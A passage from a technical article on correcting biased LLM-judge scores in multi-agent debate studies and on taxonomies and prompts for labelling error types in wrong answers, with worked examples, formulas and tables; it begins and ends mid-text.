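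The gap grows because an imperfect judge shrinks measured differences in accuracy. The denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's J and equals 0.818 here, so a debate that raised true accuracy by 10 points would appear to raise it by only 8.2.

Whether a single score is too high or too low depends on the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the point at which the two kinds of error balance:

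$$\theta = \frac{1 - Sp}{2 - Se - Sp}$$

The judge understates accuracy above this point and overstates it below. The statute judge's balance point is about 18%, so it would understate almost any realistic score. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, has a balance point of 75%. If a group of agents started a debate at 60% accuracy and finished at 85%, that judge would overstate the first score and understate the second.

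### How many human marks the correction needs

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human marks, and an honest interval has to include that uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

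Here $n$ is the number of answers marked only by the judge, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the human-marked sample. Marking more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term.

Suppose a debate produces 900 individual answers, humans mark another 200, and the statute study's rates apply. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score is ±3.2 points, which widens to ±6.6 points after the correction. Both figures wrongly treat the 900 answers as independent.

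In the paper's own example, which uses the lenient judge above and an observed accuracy of 30%, it takes about 200 human marks to get an interval less than 10 points wide. But those numbers imply a true accuracy of zero, so the interval is cut off on one side. With the same judge and an observed accuracy of 50%, it would take close to 900 marks, split equally between correct and wrong answers, to get an interval that narrow.

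A more economical method is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error directly. In the human-marked sample, it subtracts the human accuracy from the judge's, then takes that difference off the judge's score for all the other answers. In the statute study the difference is −9.9 points, and 62.1% becomes 72.0%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human marks instead:

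$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

The term in brackets is the judge's score on the unmarked answers minus its score on the human-marked sample. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 when the judge is excellent and there are plenty of unmarked answers. It is close to 0 when the judge is useless, and the method then relies almost entirely on the human marks.

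Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ is more precise still. Their formulas give the following numbers for a judge with the statute study's error rates, assuming a random sample of independent answers and unlimited judge verdicts.

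| Method | Human marks needed for a 95% interval 10 points wide |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | about 310 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 230 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 165 |
| PPI++ | about 130 |

A weak judge adds essentially nothing to the precision of an estimate. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, with only 41 to 49 human marks per comparison. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were not much better than chance. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, while a simple interval from the human marks alone would have been about 25 points wide.

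Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned this into a rule of thumb based on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between judge and human marks. A judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and below 0.2 it is better to discard its marks. The number of human marks that would give the same precision without a judge is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

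where humans mark $N_{\text{lab}}$ of the $N$ answers. The statute judge has a $\rho^2$ of about 0.57. If humans marked 100 answers out of 900, the judge would make them worth about 204.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per condition and reports no corrected statistics for conditions with fewer than 15. In a debate, each combination of agent and round is a condition. Thirty marks are enough to make the method stable but not precise. With the statute judge, 30 marks would leave an interval of at least ±10 points.

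The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, an ordinary significance test using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 falsely detected a difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The human-marked answers must also be a random sample and must not include any answers used to tune the judge's prompt. Marking the answers on which two judges disagree is a good way to find errors, but it distorts the estimate of how common they are. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the sampling scheme is fixed in advance. A researcher who uses earlier marks to choose which answer to mark next needs one of the newer extensions.

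The correction is unreliable when a judge rarely rejects anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction returned zero or less. In AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, 14 models judged feedback on faulty Python programs. They accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Youden's J is therefore around 0.2, so the correction would multiply any error in the observed score by about five. A regression model of each judge's bias reduced the largest error in estimated quality to 1.2%, but it took about 200 hours of human annotation.

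### When error rates differ between agents or rounds

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every agent saves a lot of human work. It is safe only if the judge treats all the agents alike, and CulturalRiddles has already shown judges being more lenient towards strong models' wrong answers. If the rates come from agent B's answers, the error in agent A's corrected accuracy is approximately

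$$\frac{\theta_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-\theta_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{Se_B + Sp_B - 1}$$

A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller and the error larger. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro without seeing a reference answer. Its sensitivity was 0.99 for Qwen but only 0.75 for Gemma.

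| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human marks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse and still gave an interval that looked decisive. Only PPI++ identified the right winner, but its interval did not contain the true difference. A judge with a good reference answer should distort results less, since its Youden's J is usually much higher. But on mathematics questions, where the same judge's Youden's J did not clearly differ between the two models, the shared correction still turned a near-zero difference into a deficit of 8.9 points.

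The judge's error rates can differ between rounds, just as they can between agents. Suppose true accuracy stays at 72% throughout a debate, but later responses are wordier and the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.80. Observed accuracy then falls from 62.1% to 58.5%. Correcting both rounds with the first round's error rates increases this false loss from 3.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received a follow-up message. Some messages neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and others applied pressure, for instance by expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. This follow-up resembles a revision round in a debate, where an agent reconsiders under pressure from the others. An automatic scorer then marked whether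 each reply made an unsupported claim.

On 300 matched pairs of replies, the automated scorer's labels showed that expressing confidence raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A separate rater model's labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though its overall F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916 in a balanced sample. A second rater model also gave 2.3 points, but none of the raters was human, so the gap is a disagreement between automated raters rather than a proven scorer error.

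In a debate, Crayton's identity gives the error in the measured gain as the judge's bias in the last round minus its bias in the first. The bias in a round is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections. Human marks should therefore cover the same questions in both rounds. Correcting each round separately could correct this error, but it requires many marks. Crayton tried it on another comparison with 48 marked replies per condition and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

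The two corrections also fail in different circumstances. If later answers are more often correct but the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers stay the same, Rogan–Gladen remains valid with the rates measured in the first round, while prediction-powered inference needs new human marks. If the judge's error rates change too, both corrections need new human marks.

### False changes of verdict

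Accuracy is an average, so mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. Counts of changed answers have no such protection. Suppose an agent is right in both rounds, and the judge marks the two answers independently with a sensitivity of 0.85. The verdict changes if the judge accepts one and rejects the other:

$$2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.255$$

Over two rounds, judge errors make 25.5% of always-correct agents appear to switch between right and wrong answers. Half of these false changes look like improvements and half look like losses. Over three rounds, 38% of always-correct agents show at least one false change.

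The invented example below has 1,000 pairs of answers, each pair containing one agent's answers from before and after a debate. It uses the statute judge's sensitivity and specificity and assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

| First answer → last answer | True number | Number according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong | 50 | 131 |
| Wrong → right | 100 | 172 |
| Net gain | 50 | 41 |

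The net gain is roughly right, but the judge's grades produce 131 apparent losses, more than two and a half times the true number, and only 41 of them are real. A researcher who labelled all 131 as interaction failures would attribute to the debate about 90 losses that never happened. Having a person check every apparent change would remove the false ones but still miss about 26 of the 150 real changes, because the judge gave both answers the same verdict in those cases.

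Among plausible cases, the rate of false changes is highest when the judge's errors on an agent's two answers are independent. If the errors have a correlation of $r$, the rate falls to $0.255(1-r)$, which is about 5% at a correlation of 0.8. Some judges give different verdicts on identical text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* used five runs of Mistral Large per answer because its verdicts varied, but only one run of Gemma 4 31B, which was highly consistent in preliminary tests.

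Marking each distinct answer once prevents false changes between identical answers, because they share a verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. But if an agent writes "Jupiter" in one round and "the fifth planet from the Sun" in the next, the program treats them as different answers and calls the judge twice, so the verdicts may differ.

Judges tend to make mistakes when an answer is reworded. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected correct answers that gave more detail than a short official answer, and rejected other correct answers as underspecified. An agent that adds a detail from another agent's answer could therefore go from "correct" to "incorrect" even though its underlying answer hasn't changed.

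One remedy is to ask a model whether two answers mean the same thing before grading them, and to give both the same verdict if they do. This adds a source of error, since the model could wrongly treat "Jupiter" and "Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn" as equivalent. The remedy is probably still worthwhile for short answers, provided that a person checks a sample of the pairs judged equivalent.

### Answers to the same question form a cluster

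Three agents answering 100 questions in three rounds produce 900 answers, but these answers are not independent evidence. All nine answers to a question share its difficulty and its reference answer, and after the first round the agents have read one another's work. A faulty reference can make all nine verdicts wrong. Reusing verdicts increases this dependence, because one mistake then applies to every agent that gave the same answer.

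The formula for correlated voters applies here too. Its denominator, $1 + \rho\,(\bar n - 1)$, is the design effect that *GYROval* (2026) gives for repeated measurements, where $\bar n$ is the average number of answers per question and $\rho$ is now the correlation between verdicts on the same question. With nine answers per question and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 5.8, so 900 answers carry as much information as 155 independent ones. In the earlier example, the corrected interval widens from ±6.6 points to ±10.8. Adding questions helps, but adding agents or rounds hardly does, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of answers to one question carries less information than two independent answers.

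Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error on real tests grows when the calculation accounts for clusters of related questions. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. The effect could easily be as large in debates, since the agents try to reach agreement.

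The simplest solution is to average the marks for each question and treat the question as the unit of analysis. To compare two rounds, a researcher should take the difference between each question's two averages and calculate the interval from those differences. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, can combine clustering with the judge correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for comments on 82 scientific papers. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. It assumed constant error rates throughout. A version for debates would work as follows:

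1. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all of each question's answers together.
2. Calculate the judge's score for each round.
3. Resample the human-marked questions in the same way, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity for each round.
4. Correct both scores and record the difference.

After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If the human-marked questions are among those drawn in step 1, one draw should serve both purposes. The library *evalci* (2026) already resamples whole clusters, but the judge correction is a separate step.

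The number of questions still limits these methods, however many answers the agents produce. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for standard methods, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that even clustered intervals were unreliable on small benchmarks. Its best results came from a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. Arawjo also found that bootstrap intervals were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items. A debate study with 100 questions is at the edge of that range.

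## How wrong answers are sorted into error types

The error types a study reports depend heavily on the list its labellers choose from. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) attributed 47.7% of models' wrong answers to gaps in knowledge, whereas in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) classed 5.7% as factual errors. The two studies covered different models and tasks, but they also defined the error types differently and used different rules for choosing between them.

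### Building a fixed list

Researchers usually build a fixed taxonomy from real errors. They sample wrong answers, read each one without predefined categories, and write a short note on what went wrong, a step known as open coding. They then merge notes that describe the same problem, define each resulting error type, and add rules for borderline cases. Finally, they should test the taxonomy on new answers, because it will always fit the answers it was built from.

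For the Jupiter question, the notes might read "took day to mean year", "gave Mercury a six-hour rotation" and "applied a rule about orbits to spin". The error type "misreading" could include the first note and one from another question, such as "took largest to mean heaviest".

A small sample of wrong answers can miss rare error types. A type that accounts for 2% of errors has a 13% chance of being absent from 100 independently drawn wrong answers, and a 0.2% chance of being absent from 300. In a debate, the sample should come from many questions, since nine answers to one question may all contain the same mistake. It should also include later rounds, when agents can make mistakes about one another's arguments.

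Zhang and colleagues followed most of these steps with answers to Chinese university exam questions. They sampled wrong answers from all the models they tested, nearly 60 in total, and merged their notes into five categories. GPT-4o scored the answers, but people assigned the error types.

| Category | Definition | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary knowledge gap | The model lacks specialist knowledge that the question requires, such as a legal principle | 47.7% |
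| Misunderstanding | The model misinterprets the question or misses a decisive cue, such as the word "first" | 39.8% |
| Logical reasoning error | The model has the knowledge but draws an invalid conclusion | Last three together: 12.5% |
| Factual inaccuracy | The model understands the question but states something false | |
| Format compliance failure | The answer is right in substance but has the wrong form, such as prose instead of a list | |

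Some of these error types are hard to tell apart. A model that lacks information about Mercury's rotation speed may well give a false figure, which fits both "knowledge gap" and "factual inaccuracy". To label an answer a logical reasoning error, the annotator also has to decide that the model has the relevant knowledge, and the response may not show this.

An older taxonomy for medical exams has more specialised error types. In August 2023, Roy, Khatua and colleagues collected 5,072 GPT-4 responses to practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, which they reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2024). GPT-4 had to explain its choice and say why the other options were wrong. It chose the wrong option 919 times, and medically trained annotators labelled 300 of those responses. Two recent medical graduates helped design the list of error types, and a pilot study led to further changes.

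The list has seven error types in three groups: reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. One of the reasoning types is "sticking with the wrong diagnosis", where GPT-4 commits to an answer early and keeps it despite its own later explanations. In a general list, this error would probably come under faulty reasoning, a label that is less useful for working out how to fix it. However, the more specific type has no obvious use outside diagnosis unless someone rewrites it.

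### One label or several

A wrong answer can contain several errors. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one label per answer and settled conflicts with a fixed order of priority:

1. Disciplinary knowledge gap
2. Misunderstanding
3. Logical reasoning error
4. Factual inaccuracy
5. Format compliance failure

An answer with both a knowledge gap and a misunderstanding therefore counts as a knowledge gap. The 47.7% covers every answer in which annotators found a knowledge gap, while the 39.8% covers only misunderstandings without one. If about one in twelve of the knowledge-gap answers also contained a misunderstanding, giving misunderstanding priority would make it the larger category. Readers can't work out the actual overlap from the published shares.

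Such overlap can be large. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of GPT-3.5's errors on questions from the same exam, which found faulty reasoning in 86% of cases, wrong or insufficient knowledge in 74%, and faulty reading comprehension in 50%. That is an average of 2.1 types per case. Under the priority order above, 74% of the cases would be labeled knowledge gaps, and faulty reasoning would fall from 86% to at most 26%.

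Roy and colleagues had three annotators label each response, and each annotator could attach several labels. The annotators highlighted the words that showed each error, so a reader can check a label against the text. The final data includes only labels that at least two of the three annotators chose.

Another solution is to label smaller pieces of text. *K12Vista* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) split models' solutions to school science and mathematics questions into steps. Four models then judged each step, and the majority decided its label. The eight error types distinguish lacking relevant knowledge from misapplying it. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided long reasoning into sections and used 23 error types in eight groups. In physics, chemistry and biology, 20.4% of errors were understanding errors and 17.3%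 were knowledge errors. On general reasoning puzzles, 43% were reasoning errors.

Labelling each step avoids forcing several errors into one type, but it doesn't identify which error produced the wrong answer. An agent may miscalculate in its second step, correct itself, and then misapply a rule in its fifth. For a debate study, the most flexible method is to record every error type found in the response, then choose a primary type by a published rule. Anyone who prefers another rule can recount the results without relabelling the answers.

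### Letting a model find the categories

ErrorMap replaces the human coders with a language model, and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy it produced. The analyst model, gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong response, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. In a debate, correct responses from other agents can often fill this role.

The analyst lists what a correct solution must contain, then checks the wrong response against each item and quotes the relevant words. It then gives the first major error a short title in its own words. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first error because an early mistake tends to make the later steps wrong.

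One example problem is to find all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that satisfy $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three orderings but gave only one in its final answer, and the analyst called this an "incomplete solution set". Errors like this belong to the category "missing required element".

The analyst groups the titles into at most 25 categories, working in batches of 500 and revising the categories as new titles arrive. It then assigns each title to one category. Because this step classifies titles rather than responses, a vague title can put an error in the wrong category even if the earlier analysis was sound.

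Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and found 17 categories of error, seven of which are in the table. The last column covers only MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three tests of difficult questions with known answers.

| ErrorAtlas category | All 35 datasets | Three difficult tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
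| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

The other datasets include programming, medical notes and calls to software tools, where a response can fail by leaving out a required field. The last column is a better guide to debates because debates mostly use questions like those in the three tests.

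The 3% share of factual errors in ErrorAtlas may understate how often models lack knowledge. When MMLU-Pro's creators sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand, they attributed 35% of them to a lack of specific knowledge. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues later used ErrorMap to build a separate list of error types for MMLU-Pro alone, and found a similar distribution. The 3% and 35% aren't directly comparable, because the 3% comes from more models and includes a mathematics test. But ErrorAtlas also has a category for misidentified concepts and entities, which probably includes many errors that other lists would call knowledge gaps.

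In the main accuracy check on ErrorAtlas, a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, had to choose between an error's assigned category and a random alternative. It chose the assigned category 92% of the time on average. This check was not demanding, because a random alternative is usually easy to rule out. Distinguishing "factual error" from "incorrect identification" would be a harder and more useful test.

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) forms categories more simply. A model describes the most important problem in each failed response. It then goes through the descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing type or starting a new one. Because the list of types grows as the model reads, the order of the failures could affect which types result.

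Chirkova and colleagues compared the groups with human annotators' groups on 297 failures from 12 datasets, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on these failures and 0.73 on artificial descriptions written to fit known types, so it can sort clear descriptions fairly well. Real failures are harder to sort, partly because people can reasonably group them in different ways.

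An induced list of error types can reveal problems that nobody expected, but if each round of a debate gets its own list, the rounds can't be compared reliably. The number of misreadings could appear to fall because the model split the category in two. It is better to induce the categories once, from a pilot sample that covers all rounds, and fix their definitions before labelling the main data. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues similarly reuse ErrorAtlas as a fixed list when they compare models.

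### Responses that were not really wrong

Some answers that reach the labelling stage contain no real error. Chirkova and colleagues examined 27 failed answers to biomedical questions, and the most common problem was wording or format that did not match the reference. This group had 12 or 13 answers, depending on whether a person or GPT-4o sorted them. The scoring program had looked for the exact reference text in each answer, so these failures reflected the scoring method more than the quality of the system that wrote the answers.

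The counts are not reliable estimates of how common such mismatches are, because Chirkova and colleagues left out cases where the reference seemed wrong and intended to keep at most eight examples of the same issue per dataset, though this group has more. A judge that compares meanings should remove many format mismatches before labelling begins, but it will not remove all false rejections.

A labelling model may not detect that a response is acceptable. One biomedical question was ambiguous, and the reference and the response each gave a valid answer. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B both reported that the response omitted the term "Leishmania species". Another response gave a name in English when the reference was in Russian. GPT-4o attributed the mismatch to extra information in the response, although extra text cannot prevent a program from finding a string.

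GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one in 66.3% of the 297 cases. The rate ranged from 19.0% on questions from a lifestyle forum to 94.1% on converting pizza orders into structured data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the explanations matched. In a separate check of this kind of judgment, strong models made the same decision as a person 85 to 90% of the time. Some mismatches were two valid descriptions of the same failure.

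ErrorMap has a similar problem when the reference answer includes more detail than the question requires. One user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o correctly named the active ingredient, tolcapone, but the reference also listed all the inactive ingredients. The analyst recorded the omission as an error, though many readers would have accepted the answer.

The medical-exam taxonomy has two non-error types for such cases. Annotators could choose "reasonable response" if the explanation contained no false facts or flawed reasoning, or "cannot pick any category" if they saw a flaw that fitted none of the types. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 191 of the 300 responses. About 29% of answers counted as reasonable, perhaps because some reference answers were debatable or because GPT-4's explanations persuaded the annotators. Two annotators questioned the reference answers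 in their comments.

A labelling prompt therefore needs three options besides the listed error types. "Other" is for a visible error that the list doesn't cover, and a large "other" group means the list needs revision. A second option is for responses without a real error, whose verdict or reference answer should be checked again. A third is for responses that give no reasons, since a bare "Mercury" could fit almost any error type. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoided many tasks that produce such responses because the outputs contained too little to analyse.

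### Tests for knowledge gap, misreading and overgeneralisation

The three labels used for the Jupiter question are not a standard list. LLMEval-Fair and the medical-exam taxonomy have counterparts to knowledge gap and misreading, but not to overgeneralisation. The closest match to overgeneralisation in ErrorAtlas is "misapplication of rule", a subcategory of logical reasoning error. K12Vista's "knowledge application error" also sounds close.

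The definitions need tests that a labeller can apply to the words of a response.

| Label | Test | Words that would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Name the fact that the response lacks or gets wrong. Does its argument fail once that fact is supplied or corrected? | "Mercury spins once every six hours" |
| Misreading | Write out the question that the response answers. Does it differ from the one asked, and does the response make sense as an answer to it? | "Mercury goes round the Sun in only 88 Earth days" |
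| Overgeneralisation | Write out the rule that the response relies on. Does it hold in some cases but not in this one? | "Planets closer to the Sun move faster" |

Without a further restriction, the "knowledge gap" label would apply to every wrong answer. Every response that answers "Mercury", for example, falsely claims that Mercury has the shortest day. The labeller should ignore this claim and look for a false or missing fact among the reasons given for it.

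Overgeneralisation can also look like a knowledge gap, because an agent that applies a rule about orbits to rotation seems not to know how fast the planets rotate. Overgeneralisation is the more informative label when the response states a rule that is valid elsewhere. A rule that is false everywhere is a false belief and belongs under knowledge gap.

A study also has to define "overgeneralisation" because other researchers use the word differently. *AutoSurvey* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 claims from machine-written literature surveys, none of which were supported by the papers they cited. It classed 51% as overgeneralisation, meaning that the claim went further than its source. Another 39% cited an irrelevant source or made a wrong connection to it, and 10% misrepresented what the source said. By this definition, an agent overgeneralises if it cites a source saying that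 Jupiter spins faster than Earth as proof that all giant planets do, which is true but not established by that source.

In the EVOUNA study, overgeneralisation is an error by the judge, which accepts a vague answer. CulturalRiddles has an error type for answers that are "too broad", which a labeller could easily confuse with overgeneralisation. "One of the gas giants" is too broad an answer to the Jupiter question, but it doesn't apply a rule beyond its proper range, so the test above would reject the overgeneralisation label.

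### A labelling prompt

The invented prompt below uses these definitions and, like ErrorMap, requires quotations. Unlike in ErrorMap, the labeller records every error type it finds and has the response itself when choosing among types.

> A grader has marked the response below wrong. Identify only the errors that its text shows.
>
> First check the verdict. If the answer means the same as the reference, write CHECK VERDICT and stop. If the question is ambiguous or the reference seems wrong, write CHECK REFERENCE, explain why and stop.
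>
> Otherwise, write yes or no for each type. For every yes, quote the words that show the error. Do not use the final answer itself as evidence.
>
> 1. MISREADING: The response answers a different question. Write out that question.
> 2. OVERGENERALISATION: The response applies a rule beyond the cases where it holds. State the rule, a case where it holds, and why it fails here.
> 3. KNOWLEDGE GAP: A reason for the answer is false, or the response says it lacks a fact it needs. State the correct fact.
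> 4. REASONING ERROR: The facts are correct, but a calculation or conclusion does not follow from them. Do not count an error already listed under type 2.
>
> If the text shows another kind of error, write OTHER and describe it in at most ten words. If the response gives no reasons and shows no error beyond its final answer, write NO EVIDENCE.
>
> Question: Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?
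> Reference answer: Jupiter
> Response: Planets closer to the Sun move faster. Mercury is the closest, so it has the shortest day.
>
> On the last line, write "Primary type:" followed by the first type in the numbered list that you marked yes. If you marked none, write OTHER, NO EVIDENCE, CHECK VERDICT or CHECK REFERENCE.

The labeller should mark only overgeneralisation for this response, which makes OVERGENERALISATION the primary type. It should quote "Planets closer to the Sun move faster" and explain that the rule holds for orbital speed but not for rotation.

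The order puts misreading and overgeneralisation ahead of knowledge gap because the first two are more informative about what went wrong. This order is a choice, as LLMEval-Fair's is, and a study should publish it with the results. The program should also save the yes-or-no entries and quotations, since the last line alone would not show whether an answer fits more than one type.

The labeller needs the agent's full response, even if the judge received only the extracted answer. It should not receive the agent's name, which might influence the label. Because the prompt includes only one response at a time, the labeller can't detect interaction failures. To detect those, it would also need the agent's earlier answers and what the agent read between rounds.

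### The Mercury answer under two taxonomies

The table applies this prompt and LLMEval-Fair's definitions to four invented responses, all of which answer "Mercury".

| Reason given for "Mercury" | Labelling prompt | LLMEval-Fair |
|---|---|---|
| "It spins once every six hours." | Knowledge gap | Knowledge gap |
| "It goes round the Sun in only 88 Earth days." | Misreading | Misunderstanding |
| "Planets closer to the Sun move faster." | Overgeneralisation | Knowledge gap |
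| "A day is one trip round the Sun, and Mercury's is the shortest." | Misreading | Knowledge gap |

Knowledge gaps account for one of the four errors in the first taxonomy and three in the second. A researcher who saw the first result might reword the question to make clear that "day" refers to rotation, while one who saw the second might give the agents a search tool or a table of planetary facts.

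The last row changes only because the two schemes rank error types differently. The response defines a day incorrectly and, as a result, answers a question about years. Under the labelling prompt, both misreading and knowledge gap would apply, with misreading as the primary type, while LLMEval-Fair ranks the knowledge gap first.

The third row's label changes because LLMEval-Fair has no type for overgeneralisation, and the new label is less certain. An annotator would choose knowledge gap if they think the agent lacks information about the planets' rotation periods, or logical reasoning error if they think it has that information but failed to use it. The response doesn't show which is true.

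## How consistently people and models assign error types

People who agree on whether an answer is correct often disagree about the type of error, as Nguyen and colleagues found with riddles. These disagreements also affect a study's totals, which are counts of its labels.

### Agreement that an error is absent

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for 17 types of error, including faulty reasoning, repetition and failed tool calls. The answers came from AI agents working alone, not in debates. Two people and a labelling model, GPT-5.6-sol, separately read the record of each run and decided which types of error it contained.

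Zhou and colleagues started with 60 runs that the system had recorded as failures. They kept 42 and dropped the rest for reasons such as incomplete tasks or unclear outcomes. Six of the 60 had actually given a correct or equivalent answer. With 42 runs and 17 error types, each pair of labellers can be compared on 714 yes-or-no decisions.

| Pair of labellers (October 2026) | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 on errors marked present |
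|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 86.8% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6-sol and one human, averaged over both humans | 88.0% | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Raw agreement is high because most error types are absent from most runs. The figures imply that both humans said yes about 57 times, only one said yes about 94 times, and both said no about 563 times. On average, each human said yes to about 15% of the questions, so a labeller that always said no would find no errors but still agree with them about 85% of the time.

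F1 leaves out decisions where both human labellers said no. It is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both labellers, here 114/208, or 0.55. When one labeller saw an error, the other saw the same error only slightly more than half the time.

GPT-5.6-sol agreed with one human labeller on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, a large difference that can't be seen in the model's average. A study with only one human labeller could have concluded that the model was better or worse than a second person, depending on which labeller it used.

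Pooling all 17 types may also inflate kappa. Suppose one error type occurs in 80% of answers and another in 5%, and two labellers mark them at those rates but pick the answers at random. They would match on about 79% of decisions, and the pooled kappa would be 0.58, because both mark the common type more often. Kappa would be zero if calculated separately for each type. The types in *AlphaDiana* also differ greatly in frequency. In a larger set of 2,857 wrong attempts, GPT-5.6-sol marked reasoning errors in 83% and repetition in 67%, but the humans in the agreement study marked only about 2.5 of the 17 types per run, so most types must have been rare.

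Zhou and colleagues also measured agreement only on the 17 main error types, not on the two labels that matter most for the Jupiter question. Those labels, misread tasks and missing knowledge, are optional subtypes of reasoning error, so two labellers who agree that an answer contains a reasoning error could still disagree about which subtype it is.

### A real problem with the wrong label

Labellers can also find the same problem but name it differently. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), six models marked the words that contained a problem and chose a category for it. One task had six categories of errors in short texts based on data, such as weather forecasts. Another had 18 categories of propaganda techniques in news articles.

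The researchers checked 216 of the models' annotations without seeing which model made each one. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. The models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category, for example by calling a contradictory statement "incoherent". Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test did no better on the texts based on data. Of their 108 annotations, 49 (45%) were correct and 17 had the wrong category. Only one researcher checked each annotation, so these shares depend partly on how strict that researcher was.

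Even the model annotations that the researchers judged correct often differed from the human annotations. The overlap in marked text was 51% when the categories could differ and 24% when they had to match. This suggests that people and models chose different categories for roughly half of the text they had both marked.

Such disagreements are easier to explain when each labeller quotes evidence, as the labelling prompt requires. If two labellers quote the same sentence, such as "Planets closer to the Sun move faster", but choose different labels, the definitions probably need revising. If they quote different sentences, each may have found a real error, and the answer may need both labels.

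### Rare types of error

Agreement can be close to zero for rare errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared human annotators with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. Two annotations matched if they had the same category and their marked text overlapped by at least one character. The table lists some of the categories from most to least common.

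| Category | F1 between humans | F1 between a model and humans, range for four models |
|---|---|---|
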